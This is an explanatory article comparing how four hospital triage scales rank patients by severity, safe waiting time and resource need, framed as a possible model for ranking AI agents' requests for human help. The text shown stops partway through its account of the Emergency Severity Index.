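# Severity, safe waiting time and resource need as ranking criteria: four hospital triage scales and the ranking of AI agents' requests for human help

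## What do severity, urgency and effort mean in triage?

Triage is the sorting of patients by how soon they need care. In a hospital emergency department, a nurse near the door asks what is wrong, looks for signs of danger, often takes the pulse, breathing rate and blood pressure, and assigns the patient a level on a scale, which now usually has five. The level determines the order in which clinicians see patients. The word comes from the French *trier*, to sort. The practice goes back to the French revolutionary wars of the 1790s, but civilian hospitals took it up much later. The earliest written record of systematic triage in emergency medicine comes from Baltimore in the early 1960s, according to *Emergency department triage revisited* (FitzGerald, Jelinek and colleagues, 2010).

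Four five-level scales are in wide use. The Australasian, Canadian and Manchester scales set the longest time that patients at each level should wait for care. The Emergency Severity Index, the usual scale in the United States, sets no times. It ranks unstable patients by how much danger they are in, and stable ones by how many kinds of test, treatment or consultation they will probably need.

A similar queue forms when AI agents, programs that carry out tasks largely on their own, send escalations to a human overseer. Escalations are requests or alerts that call for a decision, permission, information or intervention. An overseer who lacks time to answer them all must choose which to answer first, and could rank them by the same three criteria, because each escalation has a possible harm of some size, a time before that harm begins, and an amount of effort needed to answer it.

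### Why departments do not work in order of arrival

An emergency department cannot book its patients in advance. FitzGerald and colleagues compare it to military medicine, which has equally little control over how many casualties come and when. Planners can predict the numbers for a whole population but not who will arrive next. When patients arrive faster than staff can see them, a queue forms. Triage ranks the people in that queue, and the systematic review *Emergency Department Triage Scales and Their Components* notes that it is unnecessary where nobody is waiting. The Manchester scale's manual, *Emergency Triage* (Mackway-Jones, Marsden and Windle, 2006), says triage is for times when clinical need exceeds capacity, which it expects now and then in even the best-run departments. In many places this is now normal. Introducing a 2024 debate in a Canadian emergency medicine journal, the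 physician Paul Atkinson wrote that most hospitals miss their triage targets most of the time.

Serving patients in order of arrival would put a sprained wrist that came at nine o'clock ahead of a heart attack that came at ten past. In *Transparent comparisons of Emergency-Department prioritization policies*, DeHollander, Karwan and Casucci (2025) simulated a department with 30 beds under several queueing rules. They left out the very sickest patients, who get immediate treatment under any rule. In order of arrival, patients in the middle of the scale spent an average of 263 minutes in the department, and patients near the bottom 170. When the department served higher levels first, and used order of arrival only within a level, the middle group's average fell to 218 minutes and the bottom group's rose to 190. The overall mean changed little, from 195 minutes to 200. They call their numbers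 illustrative only, and they measured time in the department, not harm. Still, the pattern is what one would expect, because ranking adds no doctors or beds. It shortens the wait for some patients by lengthening it for others, and the case for it is that those others can better bear to wait.

This relies heavily on the nurse's ability to tell who will be no worse off for waiting longer and who needs attention at once, which is how FitzGerald and colleagues describe the task. Ranking this way also puts patients at the back of the queue at risk. Atkinson and his co-authors describe a patient whom a nurse correctly marks as urgent but who then moves back as sicker people arrive. FitzGerald and colleagues point out that a department that always cleared each level before starting the next might never reach its last patients. The Manchester editors blame much of such delays on under-resourced departments,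 and write that people found it easier to fault the ranking.

### Four words that clinicians use loosely

The Australasian College for Emergency Medicine, whose policy sets out the Australasian scale, commissioned a review of the evidence on it. In their glossary, Forero and Nugus (2011), in *Literature Review on the Australasian Triage Scale (ATS)*, separate four words that hospital staff often swap for one another:

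- *Urgency* is how quickly someone needs to see a patient in order to start treatment and to prevent deterioration or further pain and suffering.
- *Severity* is the extent of the damage: how far an illness or injury has deranged organs, muscles or bones, or how far the body has stopped compensating for it.
- *Complexity* is the difficulty of the complaint together with the resources that go into resolving it. It is the nearest of the four to effort.
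- *Acuity* is a synonym for urgency, and answers the question of how soon someone should see the patient.

According to the foreword to the review, urgency is "fundamentally different" from severity and complexity, and the definitions support this. Severity describes the patient's physical condition at the time of examination, and complexity describes the demand on the department's resources. Urgency depends on how the patient's outcome would differ if they waited instead of seeing a clinician now. If waiting would make no difference, the case is not urgent, however ill the patient is. A nurse therefore needs to know more than how ill a patient is to judge how long they can wait. FitzGerald and colleagues list the other factors in this judgement as the nature of the illness, the symptoms, whether treatment can remedy the condition, and how time affects the outcome.

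Severity is on their list too, and the guidance now in force in Australia also makes urgency depend partly on it. So severity and urgency can be different things without varying independently. Early studies of the Ipswich scale, an ancestor of the Australasian one, found that nurses' urgency levels correlated with standard severity scores for trauma and asthma, and with deaths, time in hospital and use of resources. The scale's developers did these studies themselves (FitzGerald wrote his doctoral thesis on triage), but the result is unsurprising, because very ill patients are usually also the ones who cannot wait and who need the most work. The distinction is useful for the minority of patients in whom severity, urgency and effort do not go together. Forero and Nugus asked for research on how the three relate.

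Urgency depends partly on pain. The Manchester manual gives the example of a sprained ankle, which may come with severe pain, moderate pain or none, so patients with the same diagnosis can have different priorities. Sources disagree about what else may count. For FitzGerald and colleagues, urgency also reflects the patient's circumstances and the resources at hand, so a small child in pain is more urgent than an adult, partly because a child is harder to assess. The *Emergency Triage Education Kit* (2024) from Australia's Department of Health and Aged Care, which nurses use to learn the Australasian scale, tells them to ignore how busy the department is and what resources it has. The American instructions agree. If a nurse lowered a patient's level whenever beds ran short, the level would no longer carry information about the patient.

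Acuity is the most confusing of the four words. The Australian kit repeats the 2011 definitions with little change (complexity now includes social, psychological and environmental difficulties) and still equates acuity with urgency. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) uses acuity for a level based on the patient's stability and, for stable patients, on the resources they will need. "Acuity 3" in Melbourne therefore describes how long a patient may wait, while in Boston it is largely a prediction of the tests and treatments the patient will need. It is safest to read acuity as the patient's priority level on whichever scale is in use, and to check what that level is based on. Forero and Nugus blamed this kind of interchangeable use for much of the conceptual confusion in the field and called for standard definitions.

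### Three patients who separate the criteria

A patient with anaphylaxis, a sudden and dangerous allergic reaction, needs an adrenaline injection at once. The case is as urgent as any, but the most important treatment takes moments, and according to the American handbook, a patient assigned to the top level with this condition may go home the same day.

FitzGerald and colleagues give the example of a patient with terminal cancer and no new symptoms, who is severely ill but can safely wait. The patient needs comfort, dignity and privacy, but little that the department does will alter the outcome. Their opposite example is a dislocated joint, which does not threaten life but is urgent because it hurts, may cause lasting damage if it impairs circulation, and improves quickly once someone puts it back.

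A patient with abdominal pain, normal vital signs and no sign of danger may need blood tests, a scan and perhaps a surgeon's opinion before anyone can say what is wrong. That is a lot of work, but so far the patient can wait for it.

Ranking these three patients by severity gives the cancer patient a strong claim to an early place, although being seen early would help them little. Ranking by urgency puts the patient with anaphylaxis first and leaves the other two to wait. Ranking by effort could run in either direction. A department might take the quick cases first to shorten the queue, or start the laborious ones early because their tests take time. Among stable patients, the Emergency Severity Index gives higher priority to those who need more resources.

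The examples separate the three criteria more cleanly than real patients do. Anaphylaxis is severe as well as urgent. The cancer patient becomes urgent on the day the pain gets out of control, because the definition of urgency includes relief of suffering. Tests for abdominal pain may reveal that the patient could not safely wait, so a forecast of many tests can also be a sign that the nurse does not yet know how dangerous the case is. On any scale that counts tests, an apparent measure of effort may therefore reflect uncertainty about harm.

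### Undertriage and overtriage

Undertriage is giving a patient too low a priority, and overtriage is giving one too high a priority. According to the Australian kit, undertriage puts the patient at risk, while overtriage endangers others who are waiting. A critically ill patient whom the nurse ranks too low may deteriorate in the waiting room. *Adult Triage in the Emergency Department* describes how overtriage fills treatment places with less sick patients and keeps sicker ones out.

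Overtriage therefore does harm by making other patients wait longer. In an empty department it would delay no one, but the fuller the department, the more each overly cautious ranking delays others. It is also harder to see than undertriage, because the patients it delays may never learn why they waited. A nurse who fears blame for missing a dangerous case has reason to rank patients higher, and FitzGerald and colleagues warn that hospitals whose funding depends on triage levels gain by inflating them.

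The terms "undertriage" and "overtriage" imply that there is a correct level. Forero and Nugus cite a study by Considine and colleagues in which 61% of triage decisions matched the expected level, 21% fell below it and 18% above. The expected level was itself a judgment, though, and FitzGerald and colleagues doubt that any individual patient has a single correct level, which leaves researchers without a gold standard. The correct level may also depend on the scale's criterion. If a nurse gives the patient with abdominal pain a fairly high level because of the tests to come, that may be overtriage on a scale that ranks by waiting time but correct on one that counts resources.

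### A shared ancestry, and one outsider

Three of the four scales trace back to Australia. Box Hill Hospital near Melbourne introduced a triage scale in 1976, at first with three levels and later with five. Ipswich Hospital in Queensland modified it in 1985, by the Department's dating, starting from observations of nurses at work. After looking at a patient, triage nurses did one of five things. They called a doctor and started resuscitation, gave the patient to the next free doctor, put the file at the front of the waiting list, put it in its ordinary place in the list, or encouraged the patient to seek help elsewhere or at another time. Each choice depended on a judgement about how soon a doctor ought to see the patient. The Ipswich scale made that judgement explicit in what its developers called an urgency test: under reasonable circumstances, should a medical officer see this patient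 within seconds, minutes, an hour, hours or days?

When the Australasian College adopted the scale in 1994 as the National Triage Scale, it did not want to seem to condone patients waiting for days, so it added performance standards to the levels, which it thought the public would find more acceptable. The bottom level had meant only that patients could wait for days without clinical harm, not that they should. The scale took its present name, the Australasian Triage Scale, in 2000 according to FitzGerald and colleagues and in 2002 according to the Department and to Forero and Nugus.

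The Canadian Triage and Acuity Scale was developed from the Australian scale in 1999. The origin of the Manchester scale is less clear. According to Australian accounts, it was based on Australia's National Triage Scale. But according to the Manchester Triage Group, which senior emergency doctors and nurses set up in November 1994, its members compared the triage schemes then in use, found wide differences in names and times but also common themes, and drew five levels from those themes. In the preface to their first edition, they say only that the British work "follows on from" similar work in Australia and Canada. Either way, the agreement among the three scales is weaker evidence for ranking by waiting time than it looks, since at least two of them got the idea from the same source.

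The Emergency Severity Index developed separately from this family. Two American emergency physicians, Richard Wuerz and David Eitel, conceived it in 1998. Two university teaching hospitals began to use it in 1999 and five more hospitals in 2000, and the Emergency Nurses Association now says that 94% of American emergency departments use it. Its designers first considered the patient's stability and risk of getting worse, and then what it would take to move a stable patient through the department to admission, discharge or transfer. *Undertriage of geriatric trauma patients in the emergency department* describes a hospital that combines the two approaches, sorting patients by an adapted form of the American index and labelling the levels with Manchester's colours. This scheme later became a national standard without detailed formal validation, and a ministerial regulation set its maximum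 waiting times, from immediate contact with a doctor for red to 240 minutes for blue.

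## How do the Australasian, Canadian and Manchester scales rank patients by safe waiting time?

The maximum waiting times of the Australasian and Canadian scales differ only at level 2. The Manchester limits match the Australasian ones at levels 1 and 2 and are twice as long at levels 3 to 5.

| Level | Australasian limit | Australasian performance threshold | Canadian limit | Manchester limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
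| 1 | Immediate | 100% | Immediate | Immediate (red) |
| 2 | 10 minutes | 80% | 15 minutes | 10 minutes (orange) |
| 3 | 30 minutes | 75% | 30 minutes | 60 minutes (yellow) |
| 4 | 60 minutes | 70% | 60 minutes | 120 minutes (green) |
| 5 | 120 minutes | 70% | 120 minutes | 240 minutes (blue) |

The Australasian figures come from the Australasian College for Emergency Medicine's *Policy on the Australasian Triage Scale* (2023). The Canadian limits date from the scale's first guidelines, *Implementation Guidelines for The Canadian Emergency Department Triage & Acuity Scale (CTAS)* (Beveridge, Clarke and colleagues, 1998). The 2016 revision, described in *Revisions to the Canadian Emergency Department Triage and Acuity Scale (CTAS) Guidelines* (Bullard, Musgrave and colleagues, 2017), kept them. The Manchester limits come from the 2006 manual edited by Mackway-Jones and colleagues.

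A performance threshold is the share of patients at a level whose assessment and treatment should begin within the maximum waiting time. With a threshold of 75%, a department can meet its standard even if one category 3 patient in four waits longer than the 30-minute maximum. The Canadian scale also began with thresholds, including 95% at level 2 and 80% at level 5. Beveridge and colleagues warned that under the 80% threshold some level 5 patients might wait over six hours, and that a percentage does not show whether any one person's delay was acceptable. A category 3 patient who waits 31 minutes and one who waits five hours count equally as misses.

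The scales also measure waiting time between different points, so equal numbers in the table need not mean equal waits. In Australia and New Zealand, waiting time runs from the patient's first recorded contact with staff until a doctor, a nurse under a doctor's supervision, or staff following an approved protocol begin the care the patient came for. The Canadian scale measures from triage until the patient sees a doctor. Triage may come up to ten minutes after arrival, so a level 3 patient can wait 40 minutes from arrival and still be within the target. The Manchester group counted the time to first contact with the treating clinician.

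### The Australasian scale

Triage nurses in Australia have long chosen a category by completing the sentence "This patient should wait for medical assessment and treatment no longer than…" with a length of time, as in the Ipswich urgency test, from which the Australasian Triage Scale descends. The Australasian College for Emergency Medicine's 2023 policy omits the sentence but keeps its purpose of ranking patients by clinical urgency. The college's *Guidelines on the Implementation of the Australasian Triage Scale in Emergency Departments* (2023) define urgency as "the need for time-critical intervention".

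The college allows two to five minutes for the whole assessment and does not expect a diagnosis from it. The Department of Health and Aged Care teaches nurses to check first whether the patient needs immediate intervention. If not, the nurse considers the presenting problem, checks airway, breathing, circulation and consciousness, and asks about relevant medical history. The nurse then looks for red flags, which are signs or risks of physical or psychological instability, or a high-risk history. As soon as it is clear that the patient needs urgent intervention, the nurse stops assessing and assigns the category. Patients in categories 1 and 2 go straight to a treatment area.

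The college describes each category by what might happen to the patient in a given time. In category 2, the patient is so ill, or getting worse so fast, that life or an organ may be at risk if treatment does not start within ten minutes. In category 3, the condition may come to threaten life or limb, or cause serious lasting illness, if treatment does not start within thirty minutes. In category 4, the condition may deteriorate if care does not begin within an hour. In category 5, the problem is so minor or long-standing that a two-hour delay will make no significant difference. Severity matters in all of these descriptions, mainly because it makes waiting dangerous.

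Some patients are ranked high because their treatment works only if it comes quickly. Acute stroke is in category 2, and the college gives thrombolysis, which uses drugs to dissolve a clot, as an example of a treatment whose effect depends on starting within minutes of arrival. An acid or alkali splash to the eye and a suspected twisted testicle are also in category 2, although neither threatens life.

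The need to relieve suffering is a separate reason for placing patients in categories 2, 3 and 4. The college says "humane practice" requires staff to relieve very severe pain or distress within ten minutes, severe discomfort within thirty, and lesser discomfort within an hour. Very severe pain alone can put a patient in category 2, even if its cause is harmless. A few descriptors concern danger to or from other people. Violent or aggressive behaviour puts a patient in category 2, or in category 1 if the threat is immediate and dangerous. A child at risk of abuse belongs in category 3 even if physically well.

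Category 4 also covers what the college calls "significant complexity or severity", which applies to patients who will probably need a complex work-up and consultation, a hospital bed, or both. Unlike the neighbouring descriptors, this one does not mention the effects of delay. A patient who could safely wait two hours moves up to the one-hour category because the case will take a lot of work or end in admission. The effect is small, since complexity cannot lift anyone above category 4, but a scale officially about urgency still gives some weight to expected effort. The college gives no reason for this. Laborious cases may benefit from an early start, or a need for many tests may indicate a danger nobody has yet measured.

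The 2016 edition of the guidelines, which New Zealand's college of general practitioners (RNZCGP) has put online, stated that urgency is not synonymous with complexity or severity. The 2023 edition omits this statement. The revision history records no change to category 4 in either year, so the 2016 edition probably contained both the statement and the category 4 descriptor.

If a patient has several features, the most urgent one decides the category. When in doubt, the nurse should be cautious, and physiological measurements alone must not decide the category. If the patient gets worse while waiting, or new information comes in, the nurse triages again, and tells the senior doctor in charge if the patient has deteriorated into a more urgent category. The college also wants hospitals to keep any policy of fast-tracking certain patients separate from the choice of category. For example, a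 hospital may decide to see all small children early, but it should not do so by recording them as more urgent than they are.

For categories 1 to 4, the college assumes that waiting longer than the limit may affect the clinical outcome, but the two-hour limit for category 5 is only a standard of service. The *Waiting times overview* from AIHW, Australia's national agency for health statistics, applies the same rule to all five categories, counting patients as "seen on time" in 2024–25 if their care began within the limit for their category.

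When a department cannot meet every waiting-time limit, the college asks managers to deploy staff so that patients in the more urgent categories are still seen within theirs. It allows exceptions when considering potential severity or streaming cases efficiently would make better use of staff. The category therefore sets how long a patient should wait, but managers in a crowded department have some freedom to weigh severity and effort too.

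### The Canadian scale

Beveridge and colleagues built the Canadian scale around "sentinel events", the diagnoses patients have when they leave the department, and matched each with how people with that condition usually look on arrival. They set the times by what most people would want for their own families and by the need for prompt treatment in conditions such as cardiac arrest and severe asthma. They called the times ideals and said they were not established standards of care. They also warned that it might take very large studies to detect how delay affects patients, and asked for more research on those effects.

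The first guidelines listed a limited number of complaints. A nurse whose patient had some other problem had to compare it with those on the list, which made the choice of level more subjective. Murray, Bullard and Grafstein (2004), in *Revisions to the Canadian Emergency Department Triage and Acuity Scale Implementation Guidelines*, replaced this with a fixed procedure and a standard list of presenting complaints, 165 of them in 17 groups. The procedure has five steps:

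1. The nurse picks the presenting complaint from the list, which sets a minimum level.
2. Vital signs may change that level. Signs of shock mean level 1, and borderline circulation means level 2. For patients who are short of breath, an oxygen saturation below 90% points to level 1, below 92% to level 2, and from 92% to 94% to level 3, though the nurse must also consider how hard the patient is working to breathe.
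3. The nurse asks how severe the pain is, where it comes from and whether it is new.
4. For injured patients the nurse considers how the injury happened. A high-risk mechanism means level 2 even if the patient seems well.
5. Modifiers specific to the complaint settle what is left. A chemical injury to the eye is level 2, and so is chest pain that feels ripping or tearing, because it may mean that the aorta is splitting.

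Vital signs, pain and mechanism of injury are first-order modifiers because they apply to most complaints. The others are second-order modifiers, which matter most in mental health, where a patient with a normal pulse and no pain can still be in danger. The patient gets the most urgent level that any modifier supports, though a nurse may assign the next less urgent level for a chronic, well-recognised problem or for symptoms that have completely gone.

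The procedure assigns pain a level according to its intensity, site and duration. Murray and colleagues separate central pain, which seems to come from an organ or from inside the head, chest or abdomen, from peripheral pain in the skin, soft tissue or bones. In their grid, severe, central, acute pain is level 2. Moderate pain adds one to the level number, mild pain adds two, and peripheral and chronic pain add one each, up to a maximum of 5. A new, severe headache is therefore level 2, while an equally severe, long-standing backache is level 4. Intensity counts because pain needs relief, and site and duration count because they help to predict whether the cause is dangerous.

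Shared Health's *Canadian Triage Acuity Scale (CTAS) Interactive Quick Look Booklet* (2023), from Manitoba's provincial health organisation, puts the complaint-specific modifiers before the first-order ones. The order should not change the result if the patient gets the highest level that any modifier indicates. Nurses using the booklet must also choose, from the complaints that fit the patient, the one that allows the highest level.

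#### What became of the Canadian time targets

By 2004, Murray and colleagues wrote, the Canadian scale's target times were "rarely achievable", often for reasons outside the emergency department's control. They wanted less attention to the first contact with a doctor and more to the safety of people still waiting. Nurses were to check whether waiting patients had got worse every 15 minutes at level 2, 30 at level 3, 60 at level 4 and 120 at level 5. These intervals match the targets for seeing a doctor, and the first guidelines had already recommended them for nurses.

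Longer waits also changed the triage assessment. Murray and colleagues added a blood sugar reading, historically not part of triage, for some patients with diabetes, because even fairly urgent patients now waited long enough for an undetected abnormality to matter.

The Canadian guidelines changed what should happen when a patient waits past the time limit. In 1998 they advised moving the patient up a level, so that someone at level 5 who had waited two hours became level 4. Beveridge and colleagues thought this would prevent unfair or unsafe "bumping" by later arrivals, and they doubted that the rules would always separate levels 3, 4 and 5 correctly. Under the 2004 revision, the first level stays on the record and a nurse who reassesses the patient records a separate level. Patients then move forward because their condition has changed rather than because they have waited.

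By 2016 some administrators wanted longer targets, since few hospitals could meet the existing ones. Bullard and colleagues kept the target times at each level, arguing that the times exist to put patients in the right order. But they dropped the requirement that a department meet them for a fixed percentage of its patients, which they called unachievable for busy departments. They proposed instead comparing hospitals with their own past results and with similar hospitals, with an overall goal that half of all patients see a doctor within one hour and 90% within three.

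Bullard and colleagues also acknowledged that many patients at levels 2 and 3 "will not suffer from delays" beyond 15 and 30 minutes respectively. The modifiers are deliberately sensitive rather than specific, so they catch nearly everyone who might be in danger, along with many who are not. Chest pain with cardiac features is level 2 because a few of those patients have a blocked artery that needs opening at once. To find them, Bullard and colleagues recommend that everyone in the group have an electrocardiogram that a doctor reads within 15 minutes. A waiting limit for a whole level therefore protects its most urgent members, but is a poor guide to how long a typical member could wait.

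They go further with people who have survived a dangerous accident and seem stable. Such a patient is level 2, but should not displace a lower-priority patient who is in more distress. Staff should place the patient where they can watch for deterioration. Bullard and colleagues describe such a person as "a high risk rather than high acuity patient". The level does not determine the place in the queue here, because the patient needs prompt observation but can wait for a doctor. The CTAS National Advisory Committee, which now maintains the scale, describes it as ranking patients by "acuity, risk, and care needs", a broader claim than the Australasian college makes.

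#### The frailty modifier

In 2016 the Canadian group added a modifier that has nothing to do with the presenting complaint. It lets a nurse raise a frail patient from level 4 or 5 to level 3, which cuts the target from one or two hours to 30 minutes. A patient counts as frail on any one of these grounds:

- complete dependence on others for personal care;
- use of a wheelchair, where the patient cannot do without it;
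- cognitive impairment that limits awareness of surroundings or of time;
- the late course of a terminal illness;
- wasting and general weakness;
- age over 80, unless the person is obviously robust in body and mind.

The reason is that a long wait can itself harm such people. Someone with dementia who waits for hours may become dehydrated, go without pain relief, tire and stiffen, and develop delirium, even if the sprain or rash that brought them in has not become more dangerous. If urgency is the difference that waiting makes, the modifier belongs in an urgency scale more clearly than many vital signs do. It can also change the ranking of the patient with terminal cancer and no new symptoms. FitzGerald and colleagues held that this patient could safely wait, but a Canadian nurse may assign level 3 because the illness is at a late stage.

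Bullard and colleagues' rationale mentions homeless patients among those whom long waits put at risk, "especially if unaccompanied", but their definition does not include homelessness as a ground for the modifier. In later advice to nurses, Southern Health, a health region in Manitoba, reports the national nurses' association as saying that "completely dependent" refers to patients of any age who are there without a carer. On that reading, a dependent patient whose daughter sits beside them would not qualify on this ground, since she can give water and raise the alarm. The modifier also responds to a known weakness of the scale. Research cited in *Comparing Older Adults Assigned a Low Acuity Triage Score* suggests that nurses undertriage older people.

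#### The 2025 revision

Hall, McCarron and two co-authors published a further revision of the Canadian scale in October 2025. The Canadian Association of Emergency Physicians' *CTAS NAC Committee Annual Report (2025-2026)* calls it the most comprehensive modernisation of the scale in more than a decade and reports that thousands of triage nurses have finished or begun training on it. Southern Health's *Canadian Triage and Acuity Scale (CTAS)* course page dates the roll-out in Manitoba to May 2025, before the revision was published, and says all emergency nurses must take the new course.

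Southern Health's nurses now learn much the same procedure as before, with the two sorts of modifier called "primary" and "complaint-specific". Frail patients still go to level 3, except newborns up to seven days old, who go to level 2. Premature babies under three months may count as newborns until a week past their original due date. If a patient reports more pain than the nurse can see signs of, the nurse may lower the patient's urgency by one level at most. There is no such limit on raising it if the nurse suspects a threat to life or limb behind a low pain score. For conditions in which pain comes and goes, such as appendicitis or a testicle that twists and untwists, the nurse should prefer the score at its worst, because a patient in little pain at triage may still be in danger.

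### The Manchester scale

The Manchester group drew its times from the triage schemes then in use, and its manual sets out a representative sample of four. All four had a top level for immediate care. The second level allowed less than 15 minutes in one scheme, less than 10 in two, and between 5 and 10 in the other. The lower levels differed more. Two schemes had a level of about an hour (under 60 minutes in one, 30 to 60 in the other), and two had a level of two hours. Only one gave a time for its last level, which was four hours. One of the other three called its last level "delay acceptable".

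From this the group took five levels of 0, 10, 60, 120 and 240 minutes, which representatives of emergency nurses and doctors used at national meetings to derive a United Kingdom scale. Mackway-Jones and colleagues write that agreement came quickly once the common themes were visible. The procedure recorded what hospitals were already doing, and the account of it mentions no data on what happened to patients who waited longer. Support for the times was also uneven, since most of the sample backed ten minutes at level 2 but the four-hour limit at level 5 came from a single scheme. In the second edition, the editors add that departments set target times locally and that politics influences these times as much as medicine does, particularly at the lower priorities. They regard the idea that patients differ in clinical priority as lasting.

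To find that priority, the nurse chooses one of 50 charts, each for a common presentation such as chest pain, falls, a crying baby or a worried parent. The chart lists discriminators, the signs and symptoms that separate one level from another, as questions. The nurse starts with the questions for red and works down until the answer to one is yes, and the patient gets that colour. If no answer is yes at red, orange or yellow, the patient will usually be green, so patients largely get the standard priority by default.

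Some discriminators are specific to a few charts, such as pain of a cardiac type. Six general ones recur throughout and always lead to the same level:

- *Threat to life.* An obstructed airway, absent or inadequate breathing, no pulse, or shock means red.
- *Bleeding.* Bleeding that will soon kill means red. Heavy bleeding that continues despite firm pressure means orange, and a continuing ooze means yellow.
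- *Pain.* Severe pain means orange, moderate pain yellow, and any lesser pain that is recent means green.
- *Consciousness.* An adult who is having a fit is red, one with an altered level of consciousness is orange, and one who was unconscious earlier is yellow. A child who does not respond at all is red.
- *Temperature.* A core temperature below 35°C means orange at any age. A temperature above 38.5°C means orange for a child and yellow for an adult, and an adult above 41°C is orange.
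- *Acuteness.* A problem that began within the past seven days is at least green. An older one, with no other discriminator, is blue.

Several of these rules override what staff might otherwise feel about a patient. Altered consciousness from alcohol counts the same as altered consciousness from any other cause, because the risk to the patient is the same. The editors acknowledge that the seven-day rule is slightly more controversial. They defend it by saying it is intuitive that a problem that has lasted more than a week can wait up to four more hours without clinical risk. They deny that the rule is meant to punish people for coming to hospital with old complaints.

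The group wrote the charts so that the choice of chart should have little effect on a patient's priority. For example, a patient who feels unwell and has a headache and a stiff neck should get the same priority from the charts for unwell adults, neck pain and headache. When the department is too busy for every measurement, a nurse can leave the slower ones, such as blood sugar, for a colleague to take later. Many charts then have a risk limit, the lowest priority a nurse may give until the observations are complete, so that a patient isn't put at the back of the queue because measurements are missing.

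An illness can gain priority without becoming more severe, as stroke did between the first (1996) and second (2006) editions of the Manchester scale. During that decade, doctors began to treat some strokes by restoring the blood supply to the brain, so they could do more for patients they saw early. The second edition therefore added a discriminator, acute neurological deficit, which brings patients with stroke to early assessment.

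#### Priority, diagnosis and management

A triage method could aim at a diagnosis, a decision on where the patient goes next, or a priority. The Manchester group chose priority because an accurate one helps both the patient and the running of the department, the encounter is too short for an accurate diagnosis, and a diagnosis would not determine the priority anyway, as the sprained ankle example showed.

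The group spent considerable time looking for sentinel diagnoses, which auditors could use afterwards to check whether a nurse had chosen the right level. It gave up because even a final diagnosis did not accurately predict how urgent the patient had been on arrival. The Canadian scale also started from sentinel diagnoses, each linked to its usual presentation. But Beveridge and colleagues placed some diagnoses, among them asthma and head injury, in three or four different levels, and so ran into the same difficulty.

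Mackway-Jones and colleagues also warn against confusing priority with management. Setting a priority requires only enough information to put the patient at one of five levels. Management, meaning what staff then do with the patient, may require a much deeper understanding, and it depends on the time of day, staffing and free beds. These factors don't change how urgent the patient is. Where a hospital runs separately staffed streams of care that move at different speeds, priority sets the order within each stream but not between streams. The effort a patient requires is a matter for management, where a minor wound can go to one team and a complicated illness to another. *High- and Low-Complexity Features of Non-Critical Adult Patients in the Emergency Department* describes a department that uses the Canadian scale in a similar way. Staff there assign a level with its time target, and sort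 the less critical patients by the resources that a diagnosis will probably take.

### From clinical signs to a time limit

In none of the three procedures does the nurse have to work out, for the person at the desk, how many minutes of waiting would be safe. The nurse observes signs and asks about symptoms, and the scale assigns each finding to a level. If a patient's findings are $f_1, \dots, f_n$, and $\ell(f_i)$ is the level number of each, the patient's level is

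$$L = \min_i \ell(f_i),$$

and the maximum wait is whatever time belongs to level $L$. The smallest number wins because level 1 is the most urgent. This leaves out refinements such as the Canadian allowance for chronic complaints, but it is the core of all three scales. It also means that findings do not add up. On the bare rule, a patient with three separate category 3 problems has the same limit as a patient with one, unless the nurse uses judgement to go higher.

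Australian nurses use a chart for the first check, the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Emergency Triage Education Kit primary survey findings and triage categories*. It matches signs to triage categories, so a nurse can use it without thinking about time. Consciousness is scored on the Glasgow Coma Scale, on which 15 is fully alert. A score below 9 means category 1, from 9 to 12 category 2, and above 12 category 3 if there is some other concern, such as a recent seizure. A normal score with moderate pain means category 4, and with little or no pain category 5. Blood loss ranges from category 2 if severe to category 4 if mild.

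Each scale sets its time limits by level, so the same finding can lead to different limits on different scales. The Australasian guidelines put someone who hit their head, blacked out briefly and is now alert in category 3, with a limit of 30 minutes. Southern Health's nurses learn that a history of lost consciousness after a head injury is level 3, for which the Canadian target was also 30 minutes in 2016. The Manchester discriminator for a history of unconsciousness leads to yellow, which is also the third level but has a limit of an hour. The three groups of clinicians agree on where this patient ranks but differ by a factor of two on how long the patient can wait, so the ranking seems better supported than the time limits.

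Murray and colleagues reported that some Canadian nurses had assigned levels according to the waiting times their department could achieve, instead of the patient's condition. In a department where nobody could see a doctor within 15 minutes, a nurse might record a level 2 patient as level 3, which would make the hospital's figures look better.

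## Why does the Emergency Severity Index count resources, and for which patients?

The Emergency Severity Index counts resources only for patients whom the triage nurse has judged stable and at low risk of getting worse. Patients in more danger get a level without a count. Among the stable patients, the count separates those who need little more than an examination from those who need a fuller work-up, so staff can send the two groups to different parts of the department.

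The nurse answers four questions, or decision points, in a fixed order. In version 5, which the Emergency Nurses Association published in 2023, they are:

- *Decision point A.* Does the patient need a lifesaving intervention immediately? If so, the patient is level 1.
- *Decision point B.* Is the situation high-risk, is the patient newly confused, lethargic or disoriented, or is the patient in severe pain or distress? If so, the patient is level 2.
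- *Decision point C.* How many types of resource will staff probably use before they can decide to admit, discharge or transfer the patient? None means level 5, one means level 4, and two or more mean level 3.
- *Decision point D.* Are the patient's vital signs outside the limits for their age? If so, the nurse reconsiders the level and may raise it.

### Patients in danger

At decision point A, the nurse decides whether the patient needs immediate lifesaving treatment, which does not require a diagnosis. Lifesaving interventions include helping the patient to breathe, shocking the heart back into rhythm, controlling heavy bleeding, giving blood, and injecting adrenaline for anaphylaxis. Tests do not count, however urgent. A patient with signs of a stroke who needs a brain scan quickly, but whose airway is safe, is level 2. *Emergency Severity Index (ESI)* (2012), the Agency for Healthcare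 Research and Quality's handbook to version 4, explains that if everyone with chest pain were level 1, staff would struggle to pick out the patients who need immediate treatment.

Tanabe and colleagues found that 20% of 571 level 2 patients at five hospitals had received immediate lifesaving interventions, so the index's research team widened the level 1 criteria in version 4 to include such patients. According to the Agency, level 1 still accounts for only 1% to 3% of patients, and level 2 for 20% to 30%.

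At decision point B, a high-risk patient is one who could easily deteriorate, or whose symptoms suggest a condition that needs treatment quickly. Examples include a stable patient whose chest pain may come from the heart, a patient on chemotherapy who has a fever, and a patient who is actively suicidal. A health worker pricked by a used needle may feel well but is also level 2, because the drugs that prevent infection have to start soon. Despite its name, the index ranks by urgency as well as severity at its upper levels.

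A pain score of 7 or more out of 10 obliges the nurse to consider level 2, but not to assign it. If a patient with an injured arm or leg reports pain of 10, the nurse should accept the score and treat the pain at triage with ice, elevation and, where standing orders allow, painkillers. This patient can wait as long as the limb's blood and nerve supply is intact. Patients whose severe pain comes from a kidney stone, cancer or a sickle cell crisis are level 2, and the nurse should find them a bed as quickly as possible.

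### How the count works

A patient who is neither level 1 nor level 2 reaches decision point C. The nurse compares the patient with similar patients seen before and estimates what the visit will involve, using these rules:

| Counts as a resource | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Laboratory tests on blood or urine | Tests done at the bedside |
| Electrocardiogram, X-rays | History and physical examination |
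| CT, MRI, ultrasound, angiography | Crutches, splints, slings |
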